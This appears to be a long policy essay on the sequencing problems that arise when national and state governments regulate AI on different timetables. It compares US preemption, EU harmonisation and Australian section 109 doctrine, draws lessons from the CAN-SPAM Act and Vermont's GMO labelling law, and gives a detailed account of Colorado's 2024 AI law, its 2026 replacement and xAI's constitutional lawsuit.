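# Sequencing problems when different levels of government regulate AI at different speeds

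## How national and state AI rules interact, and why timing matters

Several levels of government regulate artificial intelligence at once. The European Union has one AI law for all its member states, US states pass AI laws while Congress debates whether to override them, and Australian states legislate alongside the Commonwealth (national) government. Each level has its own timetable, so a rule from one level can cancel or overtake a rule from another while companies are still preparing to comply.

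A state can also replace an AI law before it takes effect. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending was due to start on 30 June 2026, and many companies had "likely adopted procedures" for it, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The legislature replaced the law weeks before that date, so the original will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster noted in a briefing with the same title (2026).

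*Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide from Chambers and Partners, described Colorado's change as a six-month reprieve with a lighter burden for organisations that had been preparing. That description fits companies that had put off the work, but those that had already built the risk programme and annual impact assessments had paid for things Colorado no longer requires. Such cases could become more common because many states are passing AI laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), from Tech Policy Press, counted 29 US states that had enacted AI laws in 2026 by about the middle of the year, despite federal efforts to stop them.

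### The dates in a law's life

The day a law "came in" can mean any of several dates. Enactment is the day the text becomes final, usually with an executive's signature. Entry into force is the day the text becomes part of the body of law. The date of application is the day companies must start complying, which can be months or years later. American statutes usually combine entry into force and application into a single "effective date", while EU laws keep them separate. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties were set to apply two years later, but legislators have since postponed some of them.

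Officials then issue implementing rules, which are the regulations, guidance and technical standards that tell a company what a general duty means in practice. These may appear before the date of application or well after it. Enforcement begins when a regulator or court can penalise someone. Legislators sometimes also exempt products already on the market on a given date (known as grandfathering), so two identical systems released a week apart can carry different duties.

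The time between a law's enactment and its application is meant to let companies prepare. During that time, companies can also sue, lobbyists can ask for amendments, and a higher level of government can pass a law that overrides the first. A longer delay allows better preparation but raises the chance that the law will never apply.

Another problem arises when a law sets duties before regulators have settled the rules that explain them. Colorado's replacement law requires the state attorney general to make rules before its duties apply on 1 January 2027, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complained in late October that the final rules would appear only shortly before that date. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making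 Technology Act* asked for at least twelve months between the rules and the duties. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw answered that such a statement does not bind anyone's later enforcement decisions. The Chamber's members gain from delay, but it is right on this point, because a company cannot plan around a promise of leniency as it can around a date in a statute.

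A law can also take effect before it is enforced. When Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, a federal magistrate judge suspended ("stayed") enforcement until the court ruled on the company's forthcoming motion. The order also protected companies from penalties and investigation for alleged violations up to the fourteenth day after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Without such protection, a company that ignores a law during a stay may be penalised for it afterwards. Colorado's attorney general has since agreed not to enforce either the old law or the new one until the rulemaking ends and the court decides the motion, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law as the FTC signals a new federal approach*. The new duties could therefore begin on 1 January 2027 without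 being enforced, since the attorney general is the only enforcer. McDermott still advised companies to keep preparing.

### Preemption in the United States

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Preemption occurs when a higher law displaces a state or local one. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that names the kind of law it overrides, or by implication, in which case courts infer preemption from the federal statute's structure and purpose. *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), describes two forms of implied preemption. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law. The Supreme Court has found this in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment, among other fields. Conflict preemption applies where a company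 cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

Courts apply these doctrines more broadly than their names suggest. The Supreme Court has treated obedience to both laws as "impossible" even when the company could have avoided the conflict by withdrawing its product from the market. When a federal law has an express preemption clause, a court may still find implied preemption beyond the clause's terms. Courts have at times started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, but the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently. Since a 2016 decision, lower courts have disagreed about whether the presumption still governs express clauses. As a result, a company may not learn which state duties survive until a judge rules, perhaps years after the federal law takes effect.

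The wording of a federal preemption clause can determine how much state law it overrides. A clause covering state laws "related to" a subject is broad. A clause covering requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones overrides even state rules that a company could follow alongside the federal rules, though state requirements equivalent to the federal ones survive. The Supreme Court applied such a clause to California's slaughterhouse rules in 2012, a case discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), a study of a draft federal AI bill, examines a newer phrase, "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law contains. Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice, regardless of how its drafters labeled it, and so to strike down some laws that formally regulate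 only the use of AI.

Ceiling preemption bars states from being stricter or laxer than the federal rule. Floor preemption sets a minimum and allows stricter state laws. A savings clause lists the kinds of state law that a preemption provision does not override, and Duke Sanford School of Public Policy (2022) describes floor preemption as express preemption combined with a savings clause for stricter state requirements. The federal hazardous waste statute has such a clause, and the electronic payments statute treats a state law as consistent with its own rules if it protects consumers better.

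Savings clauses do not always protect state law from federal preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that a savings clause in federal vehicle-safety law kept injured people's common-law claims outside the statute's express preemption clause, but held that federal law displaced those claims by implication.

The vehicle-safety statute bars differing state standards only when a federal standard "is in effect" for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, so state standards stand until then. A preemption clause without this condition can displace state law from the day of enactment, even if no federal agency has written a replacement. Congress can also use a sunset clause to end preemption on a set date. The draft bill that Bullock studied would have preempted state laws for three years.

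The Commerce Clause separately limits the states. It gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred from it a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review stresses that courts apply this doctrine case by case, and that state laws are not struck down merely because the federal government would prefer another policy. The R Street Institute, in *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, argues that state AI laws are more vulnerable because AI involves interstate commerce far more than older technologies did.

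xAI's suit relies on that idea. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado's 2024 law would govern a Nevada company with its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, wherever an AI system affected a single Colorado resident. The argument is harder to win than it looks. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms lay in other states. A successful challenge would also differ from preemption in what it leaves behind: the state law falls, and no federal rule need exist to replace it.

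### Harmonisation in the European Union

The EU legislates mainly through directives, which each member state must turn into national law, and regulations, which bind people and companies directly in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation. If a national law conflicts with it, national courts must not apply that law, though it stays on the books. The EU's Court of Justice established this principle in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964 and clarified it in *Simmenthal* in 1978.

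Harmonisation replaces differing national rules with one EU rule, which limits what member states may add. Full harmonisation works much like an American ceiling, and minimum harmonisation like a floor. The AI Act leans towards the ceiling. According to its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. It allows them, for example, to give workers more protection and to restrict remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, more tightly than the Act does.

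Even a directly binding EU regulation requires action by member states. Under the AI Act, they must name the market surveillance authorities that enforce most of it, set penalties within the Act's limits, and provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision. The EU can set a single date for the Act to apply across the Union, but it cannot control when each parliament creates and funds its national enforcer.

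In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), the Court of Justice held that, before a directive's deadline, an EU member state must not adopt measures liable to seriously compromise the directive's intended result. Much the same question arises when a government wants to legislate after an EU regulation has entered into force but before it applies.

### Section 109 in Australia

Australia's Constitution lists the Commonwealth's powers, and artificial intelligence is not among them. A national AI law would have to rely on powers over subjects such as corporations, interstate trade and communications. The states may legislate on almost anything. If a state law conflicts with a Commonwealth law, the Commonwealth law prevails under section 109, and the state law is invalid "to the extent of the inconsistency".

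A state law is clearly inconsistent with a Commonwealth law when nobody can obey both, or when one removes a right that the other confers. The High Court also uses a broader test, which Justice Isaacs set out in *Clyde Engineering v Cowburn* (1926). If the Commonwealth Parliament meant its statute to be the whole law on a subject, the statute "covers the field", and a state law in that field fails even if a company could comply with both. Commonwealth drafters can avoid this result by declaring in the statute that Parliament does not mean to exclude state laws, but a state law that directly conflicts with the statute still fails.

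Australia's High Court reads "invalid" in section 109 of the Constitution as "inoperative", so a state law displaced by a Commonwealth law revives if Parliament repeals the Commonwealth law. But Parliament can restore a state law only for the future, even if it displaced that law by accident. In *Viskauskas v Niland* (1983), the High Court held that the Commonwealth's Racial Discrimination Act covered the field and displaced New South Wales's provisions on racial discrimination. Parliament soon amended the Act to declare, with retrospective effect, that it had never meant to exclude state laws. In *University of Wollongong v Metwally* (1984), a majority of the Court ruled that the amendment could not revive the state provisions for the period before it was passed.

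Governments can avoid the contest by agreement. Australian states may refer a subject to the Commonwealth Parliament, as they did with company law in 2001, so that a single national statute governs it. Alternatively, each government can enact matching text, usually known as mirror legislation. Governments took this approach to work health and safety law, but at different speeds. New South Wales's version of the model law began in January 2012 and Western Australia's in March 2022, while Victoria kept its own statute.

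### Four timing problems

The three systems have different legal mechanisms but share the same problems. One is that a higher level of government may displace a lower-level rule before it ever applies. Suppose a state passes a law in January 2027 that requires audits of hiring software from July 2028. A software company spends sixteen months building an audit process, and then in May 2028 the national parliament forbids state rules on hiring software. The company has paid for a process that the law no longer requires, while a rival that did nothing because it expected the state law to be displaced has saved the money. Job applicants in the state never get the law's protection. When the next state deadline approaches, more companies will be inclined to take the risk of not preparing.

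A higher-level rule may also displace state law immediately, while its own requirements take effect much later. For example, a national statute might stop states from enforcing chatbot safety rules on the day it is signed and give an agency eighteen months to write national ones. If the agency finishes a year late, no specific safety rule binds chatbot companies anywhere in the country for thirty months. This is an interim gap, a period in which one level's rule no longer binds, or does not yet bind, and no other level's rule covers the same conduct. General consumer and negligence law may still apply, so the gap is rarely complete. A condition like the one in the vehicle-safety statute would close it, but companies would have to follow the state rules for thirty months and then switch.

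Legal duties can take effect before the regulator responsible for them exists. Suppose a union of several countries requires suppliers of medical AI to report serious malfunctions to their national regulator from 1 August, but one country's parliament has not yet passed the bill that sets up its regulator. A supplier there that finds a malfunction on 3 August must report it but has no office to report it to, while a competitor across the border can file its report as normal. The supplier also cannot get official guidance or know whether a regulator that opens the following spring will look back at what happened in August.

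Definitions diverge when legislatures write them in different years, particularly if they rest on a technical measure. Suppose a 2025 state law covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the main training run and any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A 2027 national law keeps the threshold but counts only the main run. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning exceeds the state threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but not the national one. If the national law preempts state duties only for the developers it covers, this company remains under state law while its larger rivals are subject only to national law. If the national law preempts all state rules on the subject, neither law covers the company.

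### Whether uniform rules should come early

The case for early uniform rules usually begins with cost, since companies sell the same AI systems across a whole country and differing state rules make them comply many times over. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, warned when he signed the 2024 law that a "patchwork" of state regulation could hamper innovation. The stronger argument is that government needs time to prepare. Bullock argues that AI may have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only a national government has the expertise and legal authority to respond at that scale. Nobody can build that capacity in months, so the work has to start before the need is obvious. Illinois's law on audits of AI developers illustrates the limits of state regulation. It gives no explicit power to make detailed rules, and developers choose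 and pay their own auditors, so auditors will tend to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and police conflicts of interest. Delay also risks more waste, because each year of state rulemaking adds compliance work that a later national law may make useless. The argument assumes that the national rule will work when it replaces the state rules, and Bullock, who wants federal legislation soon, doubted that the Commerce Department would treat the job as a priority.

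The case for letting states go first is that early rules are likely to be wrong, and a state's mistake is smaller and easier to correct than a national one. Adkins and colleagues record that opponents of broad preemption have long appealed to experimentation and to the closer accountability of state governments. They also cite the legal scholar Roderick Hills, who argues that state regulation makes Congress more honest and accountable. Recent AI legislation gives the case some support, since the draft federal bill took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from a Californian law. State laws have also proved far easier to pass than federal ones. An early national rule with broad preemption could therefore lock in whatever Congress understood in 2026 and block the stricter state laws that Bullock expects to become politically possible as the risks grow. For that reason, Bullock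 judged the draft harmful on balance as written, though he called its federal provisions the best yet proposed. However, states learn little from laws that never take effect. Colorado's legislators rewrote their law before it applied, so the original version prompted debate but gave no evidence about its effects.

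## Two earlier cases outside AI: spam email and genetically modified food labels

No state AI law has yet been enacted, preempted, and replaced by a binding federal rule. Two state laws outside AI have: California's 2003 ban on unsolicited commercial email and Vermont's 2014 law on labels for genetically modified food. Congress preempted each within a month of the date it was due to take effect. The federal spam rules applied at once, but companies did not have to comply with the federal food-labeling rules until more than five years later.

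### California's spam ban

Spam passed half of all email for the first time in 2003. By the end of that year, 36 states had laws on commercial email (Ford 2005, *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*). Of these, 32 banned false subject lines, false routing information or the use of someone else's return address, and 21 required senders to offer a way to opt out of later messages. California's SB 186, which Governor Gray Davis signed on 23 September 2003, went much further and banned unsolicited email advertisements sent from California or to a California address. Only Delaware had a comparable ban. Under the California law, recipients, email providers and the attorney general could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident, according to a California State Assembly summary.

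SB 186, California's ban on sending marketing email without consent, was due to apply on 1 January 2004. Companies had some reason to delay preparing, since a legal commentary on Mondaq described the law's future as uncertain and a constitutional challenge as almost inevitable. President George W. Bush then signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003. The federal Act also took effect on 1 January, so there was no gap in regulation, but its standard was weaker. Marketers could email anyone without prior consent, provided they used honest headers and subject lines, gave a postal address and honoured requests to stop. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributed the Act's wide industry support mainly to its preemption of state laws, including California's.

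The preemption clause covers state rules that "expressly" regulate commercial email, but it spares those that prohibit "falsity or deception" in some part of the message. (The draft AI bill that Bullock studied has a similar trigger, "specifically regulating".) The version in the U.S. Code (2010) also exempts state laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass, contract and tort law, and laws on fraud and computer crime. The clause removed the consent rules in California and Delaware, the opt-out rules in 21 states and the subject-line tags that 22 states required, such as "ADV" for an advertisement. Bans on false headers survived. Laws in fifteen states against selling software that fakes routing information also survived, because they regulate the sale of software and not the sending of email.

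Congress had a practical reason for a single rule. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so a sender could not tell which state's law applied. Ford gives the example of a pornographic advertisement. Its subject line had to begin with "adv:adult" in Arkansas and "ADV:ADLT" in Alaska, so no single subject line could satisfy both states.

Marketers and recipients went more than five years without knowing exactly which state claims the exception for deception allowed. Ford argued that courts should read it broadly, since no legitimate marketer needs to deceive, and that states could keep their own remedies, including private lawsuits, which the federal Act does not give to ordinary recipients. In April 2009 a federal court in California agreed in part, letting claims under the surviving part of the state's law go ahead despite the defendants' argument that "falsity or deception"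 meant fraud (Orrick, 2009). That August a federal appeals court read the exception more narrowly in *Gordon v. Virtumundo*, holding that the Act displaced a Washington resident's claims about messages that identified their sender incompletely. Washington's attorney general still describes the state's spam law as unaffected by preemption, because it covers only falsity and deception.

Spam did not fall when the Act took effect. Ford collected the early figures, which came mostly from companies that sold filters. Postini found that spam reached a new high of 84.9% of the mail it handled in the Act's first week, while Brightmail's figure stayed at about 60%. Seven months later, a study of 250,000 emails by MX Logic found that only 1% of spam complied with the Act. Fifteen years after the Act, an opinion article in The Hill put spam at more than half of all email traffic.

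These figures show that the federal law failed to stop spam, but not that California's ban would have done better. Many spammers forged their headers, hijacked other people's computers or worked from abroad, and they would have ignored a state ban as readily as a federal rule. However, Ford cited studies tracing most American spam to 200 or fewer servers, so a few large private lawsuits might have had some effect. Preemption probably had its clearest effect on lawful marketers, who kept the right to email Californians without asking permission.

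### Vermont's food labels

Vermont's governor signed Act 120 on 8 May 2014, requiring food produced wholly or partly with genetic engineering to be labelled as such from 1 July 2016. Maine and Connecticut had already passed labelling laws, but trigger clauses delayed the requirements until other states acted. LeClercq (2025) describes a wider practice of states passing bills meant to recruit other states to their position. Opponents chose to sue Vermont because its law had no trigger clause, as FoodNavigator-USA's *First Amendment challenge to Vermont GMO labeling law does not stand up* (2014) explained.

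The Grocery Manufacturers Association and other trade groups argued that Vermont's labelling law violated free speech and the Commerce Clause, and that existing federal law preempted it. In April 2015 Judge Christina Reiss refused to block the law while the case went on. She noted that the Commerce Clause argument might grow stronger if more states passed conflicting labelling laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws* (2015). Going first helped Vermont in court because the burden of conflicting rules was still hypothetical. The trade groups appealed, but their members had to prepare for the law in the meantime.

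The law put pressure on companies far beyond Vermont, which has about 0.2% of the US population. The fine was $1,000 per day for each product, however many units a company sold, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Advertising and Marketing Law Alert*. National manufacturers had to either make separate packages for Vermont or change their labels everywhere. Campbell's said in January 2016 that it would label its products nationwide. In March a Senate bill to replace state labelling laws with a voluntary scheme failed, and two days later General Mills announced nationwide labels. Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra made similar announcements that month.

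President Barack Obama signed the federal law on 29 July 2016, 28 days after Vermont's took effect. On 2 August, Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, announced that the state would stop enforcing its law (Bizzozero, 2016, *Vermont AG Will Not Enforce GMO Food Labeling Law*). The state had barely begun to enforce it. To allow for old stock, Vermont's law presumed until 1 January 2017 that packaged food on the shelves had shipped before the start date (Covington, 2015, *Court Allows Vermont's GMO Labeling Law to Go Into Effect*).

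There is little systematic evidence of what the companies did next. Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont Attorney General Sorrell will not enforce GMO food labeling law* reports Sorrell saying that "many companies" were disclosing genetic engineering because of Vermont's law and that he hoped they would continue. He was defending a law he could no longer enforce, and he gave no count. The later federal rule let companies keep labels designed for the displaced state laws until the end of 2021, after which they had to use the federal term, "bioengineered". Companies that had relabelled for Vermont therefore had to change their packaging again, while those that had ignored Vermont's law had to change it at most once.

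The federal ban on state labelling rules took effect when the law was signed, but Congress gave the US Department of Agriculture two years to write the national standard. The department published a proposal in May 2018 and the final rule on 21 December 2018, almost five months late. Companies had to start identifying the affected foods and gathering records by 1 January 2020, or a year later for small manufacturers, and full compliance became mandatory on 1 January 2022 (Goodwin 2018).

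The interim gap therefore lasted five years and five months, from 29 July 2016 to 1 January 2022. The department took 29 months to write the rule, missing its deadline by less than five months, and then gave companies another three years to comply. If it had met its deadline and allowed the same time for compliance, the gap would still have been about five years. Congress could have avoided the gap with a condition like the one in the vehicle-safety statute.

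The national standard was also narrower than Vermont's law. Covington's *USDA Issues Final Rule on National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018) notes that it excluded certain highly refined ingredients. For example, ice cream whose only modified ingredient was refined sugar could need a label in Vermont but not under the federal rule. Companies could also disclose through a digital link or a text message, which shoppers cannot read without a phone.

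### State laws as pressure on Congress

*Against Preemption* (2007), by the legal scholar Roderick Hills, offers an explanation for why Congress acted at all. Hills argues that Congress tends to avoid divisive questions, leaving them to agencies while its members attend to constituents. A state law that regulates business breaks this pattern because the affected companies go to Congress for relief. Hills argues that business groups seek preemption more consistently than their opponents resist it, so a controversy is more likely to reach Congress when business has to ask for action. The opponents rely on publicity, which makes the debate more visible. Hills therefore wants judges to leave state law in place when a federal statute is unclear about preemption.

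The food case fits this account well. The House passed a bill for voluntary labels in 2015. After that approach failed in the Senate and Vermont's deadline arrived, Congress adopted a mandatory standard, and an industry that had fought labels accepted them in return for uniformity. Sorrell credited Vermont with spurring Congress, and although he had an interest in saying so, the order of events supports his claim. But Congress still avoided hard questions, leaving the Department of Agriculture to decide which foods counted. The department received more than 112,000 responses to its preliminary questions and another 14,000 comments during the formal comment period (USDA, 2018).

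California deserves less credit for the federal spam law. A Senate committee had approved the bill, with its preemption clause, in July 2003, two months before Davis signed SB 186. Several earlier federal bills had failed, and pressure for a law had built up across dozens of states. California's ban may have hurried the final vote, but Congress was already considering the issue.

State laws do not always lead Congress to act. California required companies to notify people of data breaches in 2002, and 44 other states followed. Companies had much the same reason to want one national rule as they did with spam and food labels, but Congress had still passed no general notification law by the time of Bellia's 2009 review of the record, *Federalization in Information Privacy Law*. Congress did act on spam and food labels, so those cases make pressure from state laws look more reliable than it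 is.

A harder objection to Hills is that companies that go to Congress to escape a strict state rule will bargain for a weaker one. Bellia observes that preemption is sometimes the main purpose of a federal statute that responds to state activity. CAN-SPAM fits that description for Californians, who lost a ban and the right to sue over unsolicited messages. But it gave new protection to residents of the fourteen states without a spam law. The federal food standard was also weaker than Vermont's law, but it was stronger than the voluntary scheme the House had approved, and it eventually covered every state. These results limit Hills's argument but do not refute it, because he claims only that Congress will debate the rules more openly, not that the rules will be strict.

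### Buzbee's case against ceilings

Legal scholar William Buzbee is more concerned with what happens after Congress acts. His *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) calls ceiling preemption a "unitary federal choice", because one institution decides once and nobody else may add to the decision. That institution may have poor information, the industry may capture it, or it may never return to the subject. A floor leaves states and courts free to respond when the federal rule turns out badly. Supporters of ceilings answer that companies need to know the rules to plan, and Buzbee (2009) accepts that a floor can leave them facing several lawmakers and overlapping duties.

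Vermont's experience supports Buzbee's warning about relying on one institution. When the department was slow, no state could act in its place, whereas a federal floor would have kept Vermont's labels on the shelves for the whole 65 months. The loss also affected people outside Vermont, since companies had been relabelling nationwide to satisfy that one state.

The evidence from spam is weaker. States had been experimenting for years while spam grew, and by Ford's own account their laws had not been very effective either. Ford still complained that Congress had cut off the experiments, and subject-line tags might have made filtering easier. But Arkansas and Alaska had conflicting labels, a problem that a federal floor would have left in place. A sender who cannot tell which state a recipient lives in has a good case for one rule. A food manufacturer's case is weaker, because it can comply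 everywhere by using the strictest label, and several did. CAN-SPAM was also not a complete ceiling, because it made an exception for state laws against deception.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Both laws dealt with finished products. An inspector can read a food package, and a recipient can see whether an email has an opt-out link. Many AI laws instead regulate how a developer tests a system, documents it and responds when it fails, and a company cannot start and stop that work as easily as it reprints a label. Preparing for an AI law that never applies may therefore waste more money than it did in the two earlier cases.

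The delay was also tolerable because the technology changed slowly. Modified maize was much the same crop in 2022 as in 2016, so the federal label still suited the product when it became mandatory. A comparable delay for AI would span many generations of models, and a definition written at the start might no longer describe the systems on sale. That strengthens Buzbee's objection to a fixed ceiling and makes an interim gap more harmful. It also weakens the case for keeping an early state law in force unchanged, since that law would become outdated just as quickly.

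## Colorado's AI law: postponed, challenged in court and replaced before it took effect

Colorado's legislature postponed the state's 2024 AI law once and then replaced it. No federal statute forced it to do so, whereas Congress overrode California's spam ban and Vermont's food labels. The replacement law applies from 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit and unfinished rules make a first enforcement case unlikely before the middle of that year.

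### Two years of changing dates

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, and companies had until 1 February 2026 to prepare. Within a month, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, published a letter promising to revise the law before that date. Legislators tried repeatedly, but the only change they could agree on was to move the date to 30 June 2026, which they did in August 2025, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. PYMNTS's *Colorado Delays AI Act to June 2026; Businesses Get Breathing Room* pointed out that the next regular session would end in May, leaving only weeks for the attorney general to issue rules and for employers to adapt.

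In March 2026 the Colorado AI Policy Work Group produced a draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), to repeal and replace the 2024 law. xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April, the federal government joined the suit on 24 April, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. After failing for two years to amend the law, legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May to replace it. The Senate passed the bill on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the 2024 law was due to apply.

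Colorado's 2024 law may have taken effect, although lawyers usually say it never did. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, calls it "never implemented". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the 2024 provisions, but nearly all of the act, including the repeal, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, this means the 2024 duties began on 30 June 2026 and last until the end of the year. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) fits that reading, since it relies partly on a rule-writing power in the 2024 law. The question has had little practical effect, because only the attorney general can enforce either law and the April order forbids enforcement. If the literal reading is right, that order, rather than the repeal, has protected companies since June.

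### What the replacement changed

Both laws concern "consequential decisions", meaning decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. They divide duties between developers, who make or sell a system, and deployers, who use it to make decisions about people.

The 2024 law applied to "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. The 2026 law instead covers "automated decision-making technology". This includes any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The law's duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for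 example by scoring, ranking or recommending. It does not cover spam filters, ordinary spreadsheets or tools that only summarise documents for a human reviewer.

| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "high-risk" AI system | Technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
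| Internal work | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
| Before a decision | Notice to the person | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible | Account of the technology's role within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
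| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

If an employer uses software to rank job applicants and rejects a woman ranked near the bottom, the 2026 law requires the employer to have posted a notice that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain in plain language what the tool contributed and tell her how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of data about her. She can correct factual errors, though not the score itself. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to overturn the decision and does not simply default to the software's output. The 2024 law would also have required the employer to run a risk programme and assess the software for bias, whether or not anyone complained.

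That difference matters because a rejected applicant sees only her own case. She may learn that the software ranked her low, but not that it tends to rank women low. An impact assessment could reveal such a pattern. The 2026 law relies more on individuals to notice a problem and on existing discrimination law to remedy it. It strengthens those remedies slightly by dividing liability in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A contract cannot make one of them cover damages for the other's own discrimination, and because of that rule the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

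Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* calls the new framework "decidedly narrower". The framework gives insurers, lenders, hospitals and makers of federally regulated medical devices exemptions or credit for complying with existing rules. But the new law reaches further in some respects. The 2024 law excused many deployers with fewer than fifty employees from its risk programmes and impact assessments, but the 2026 law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

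California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only if the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. An employer can therefore fall outside California's rules if its recruiters understand the software's rankings, review them alongside other evidence and have the power to reject them. The same employer may still owe notices to applicants in Colorado.

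The General Assembly appropriated only $46,190 for the attorney general to enforce the law in the budget year that began in July 2026, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. That provision expires in 2030.

### What xAI and the federal government argue

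xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, brought six constitutional claims against the 2024 law. Its argument that Colorado cannot regulate a company based elsewhere is one of them. The company also argued that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and favouring some viewpoints over others. It said the duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" would make developers abandon objective answers for Colorado's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. A further claim was that the law's key terms were too vague to follow. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) quotes the complaint's objection that the statute lacked any legislative findings of the discrimination it prohibited.

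xAI's equal protection claim gave the federal government a way into the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the United States to join an equal protection suit if the federal attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance. The acting attorney general did so, and the judge admitted the government on the day it asked, as the case file in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records. The government did not need to argue that federal law preempted Colorado's, which would have been difficult without a federal AI statute. It was the Trump administration's first court action against a state's AI regulation, four months after Executive Order 14365 had singled out Colorado's law.

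The Justice Department said that the 2024 law, by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, would push them to adjust their systems by race and sex. It also objected to the law's exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This second objection is easier to win, because the Supreme Court has become much more hostile to racial preferences, notably in its 2023 ruling on university admissions. The objection to rules on unintended differences applies far beyond AI, because federal employment law has long made employers liable for some practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court has never held that unconstitutional.

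Colorado has not yet answered either complaint. Its answer to xAI was due on 12 June, but the April order suspended all deadlines. Mekelburg reports in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that the attorney general's office declined to comment when the Justice Department joined the suit. If the case continues, the state will probably argue that the law regulates business decisions, not opinions, and use the Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling to contest the interstate commerce claim.

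The court has not ruled on any constitutional question. It let the government join the case and approved a pause that all the parties wanted, without considering who was likely to win. As of 16 November, the docket showed no motion for an injunction, and the only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

The pause is unusually broad. xAI had asked the court to stop Colorado from enforcing the law against xAI, but the order bars the state from enforcing it against anyone. The magistrate judge said the pause would not harm people outside the case, which is doubtful because those people include the job applicants and tenants the law was meant to protect. If xAI had won an injunction over Colorado's opposition, it would probably have done less for other companies, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts generally cannot block a policy for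 people who have not sued.

The new law also drops much of what xAI and the government attacked, including the duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity programmes. The April order allows xAI to amend its complaint, and the company could still object to the required notices as compelled speech. But courts usually review requirements that businesses disclose plain facts more leniently than other restrictions on speech. xAI may also struggle to show that the law affects it. A general chatbot falls outside the definition if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them, so xAI could keep Grok outside the law by its own choices.

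### Rules due on the day the duties begin

The 2026 law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what deployers must disclose after an adverse decision and how people can exercise their rights. It also allows rules that clarify the term "materially influence". The rules could therefore become final on the same day companies must start following them.

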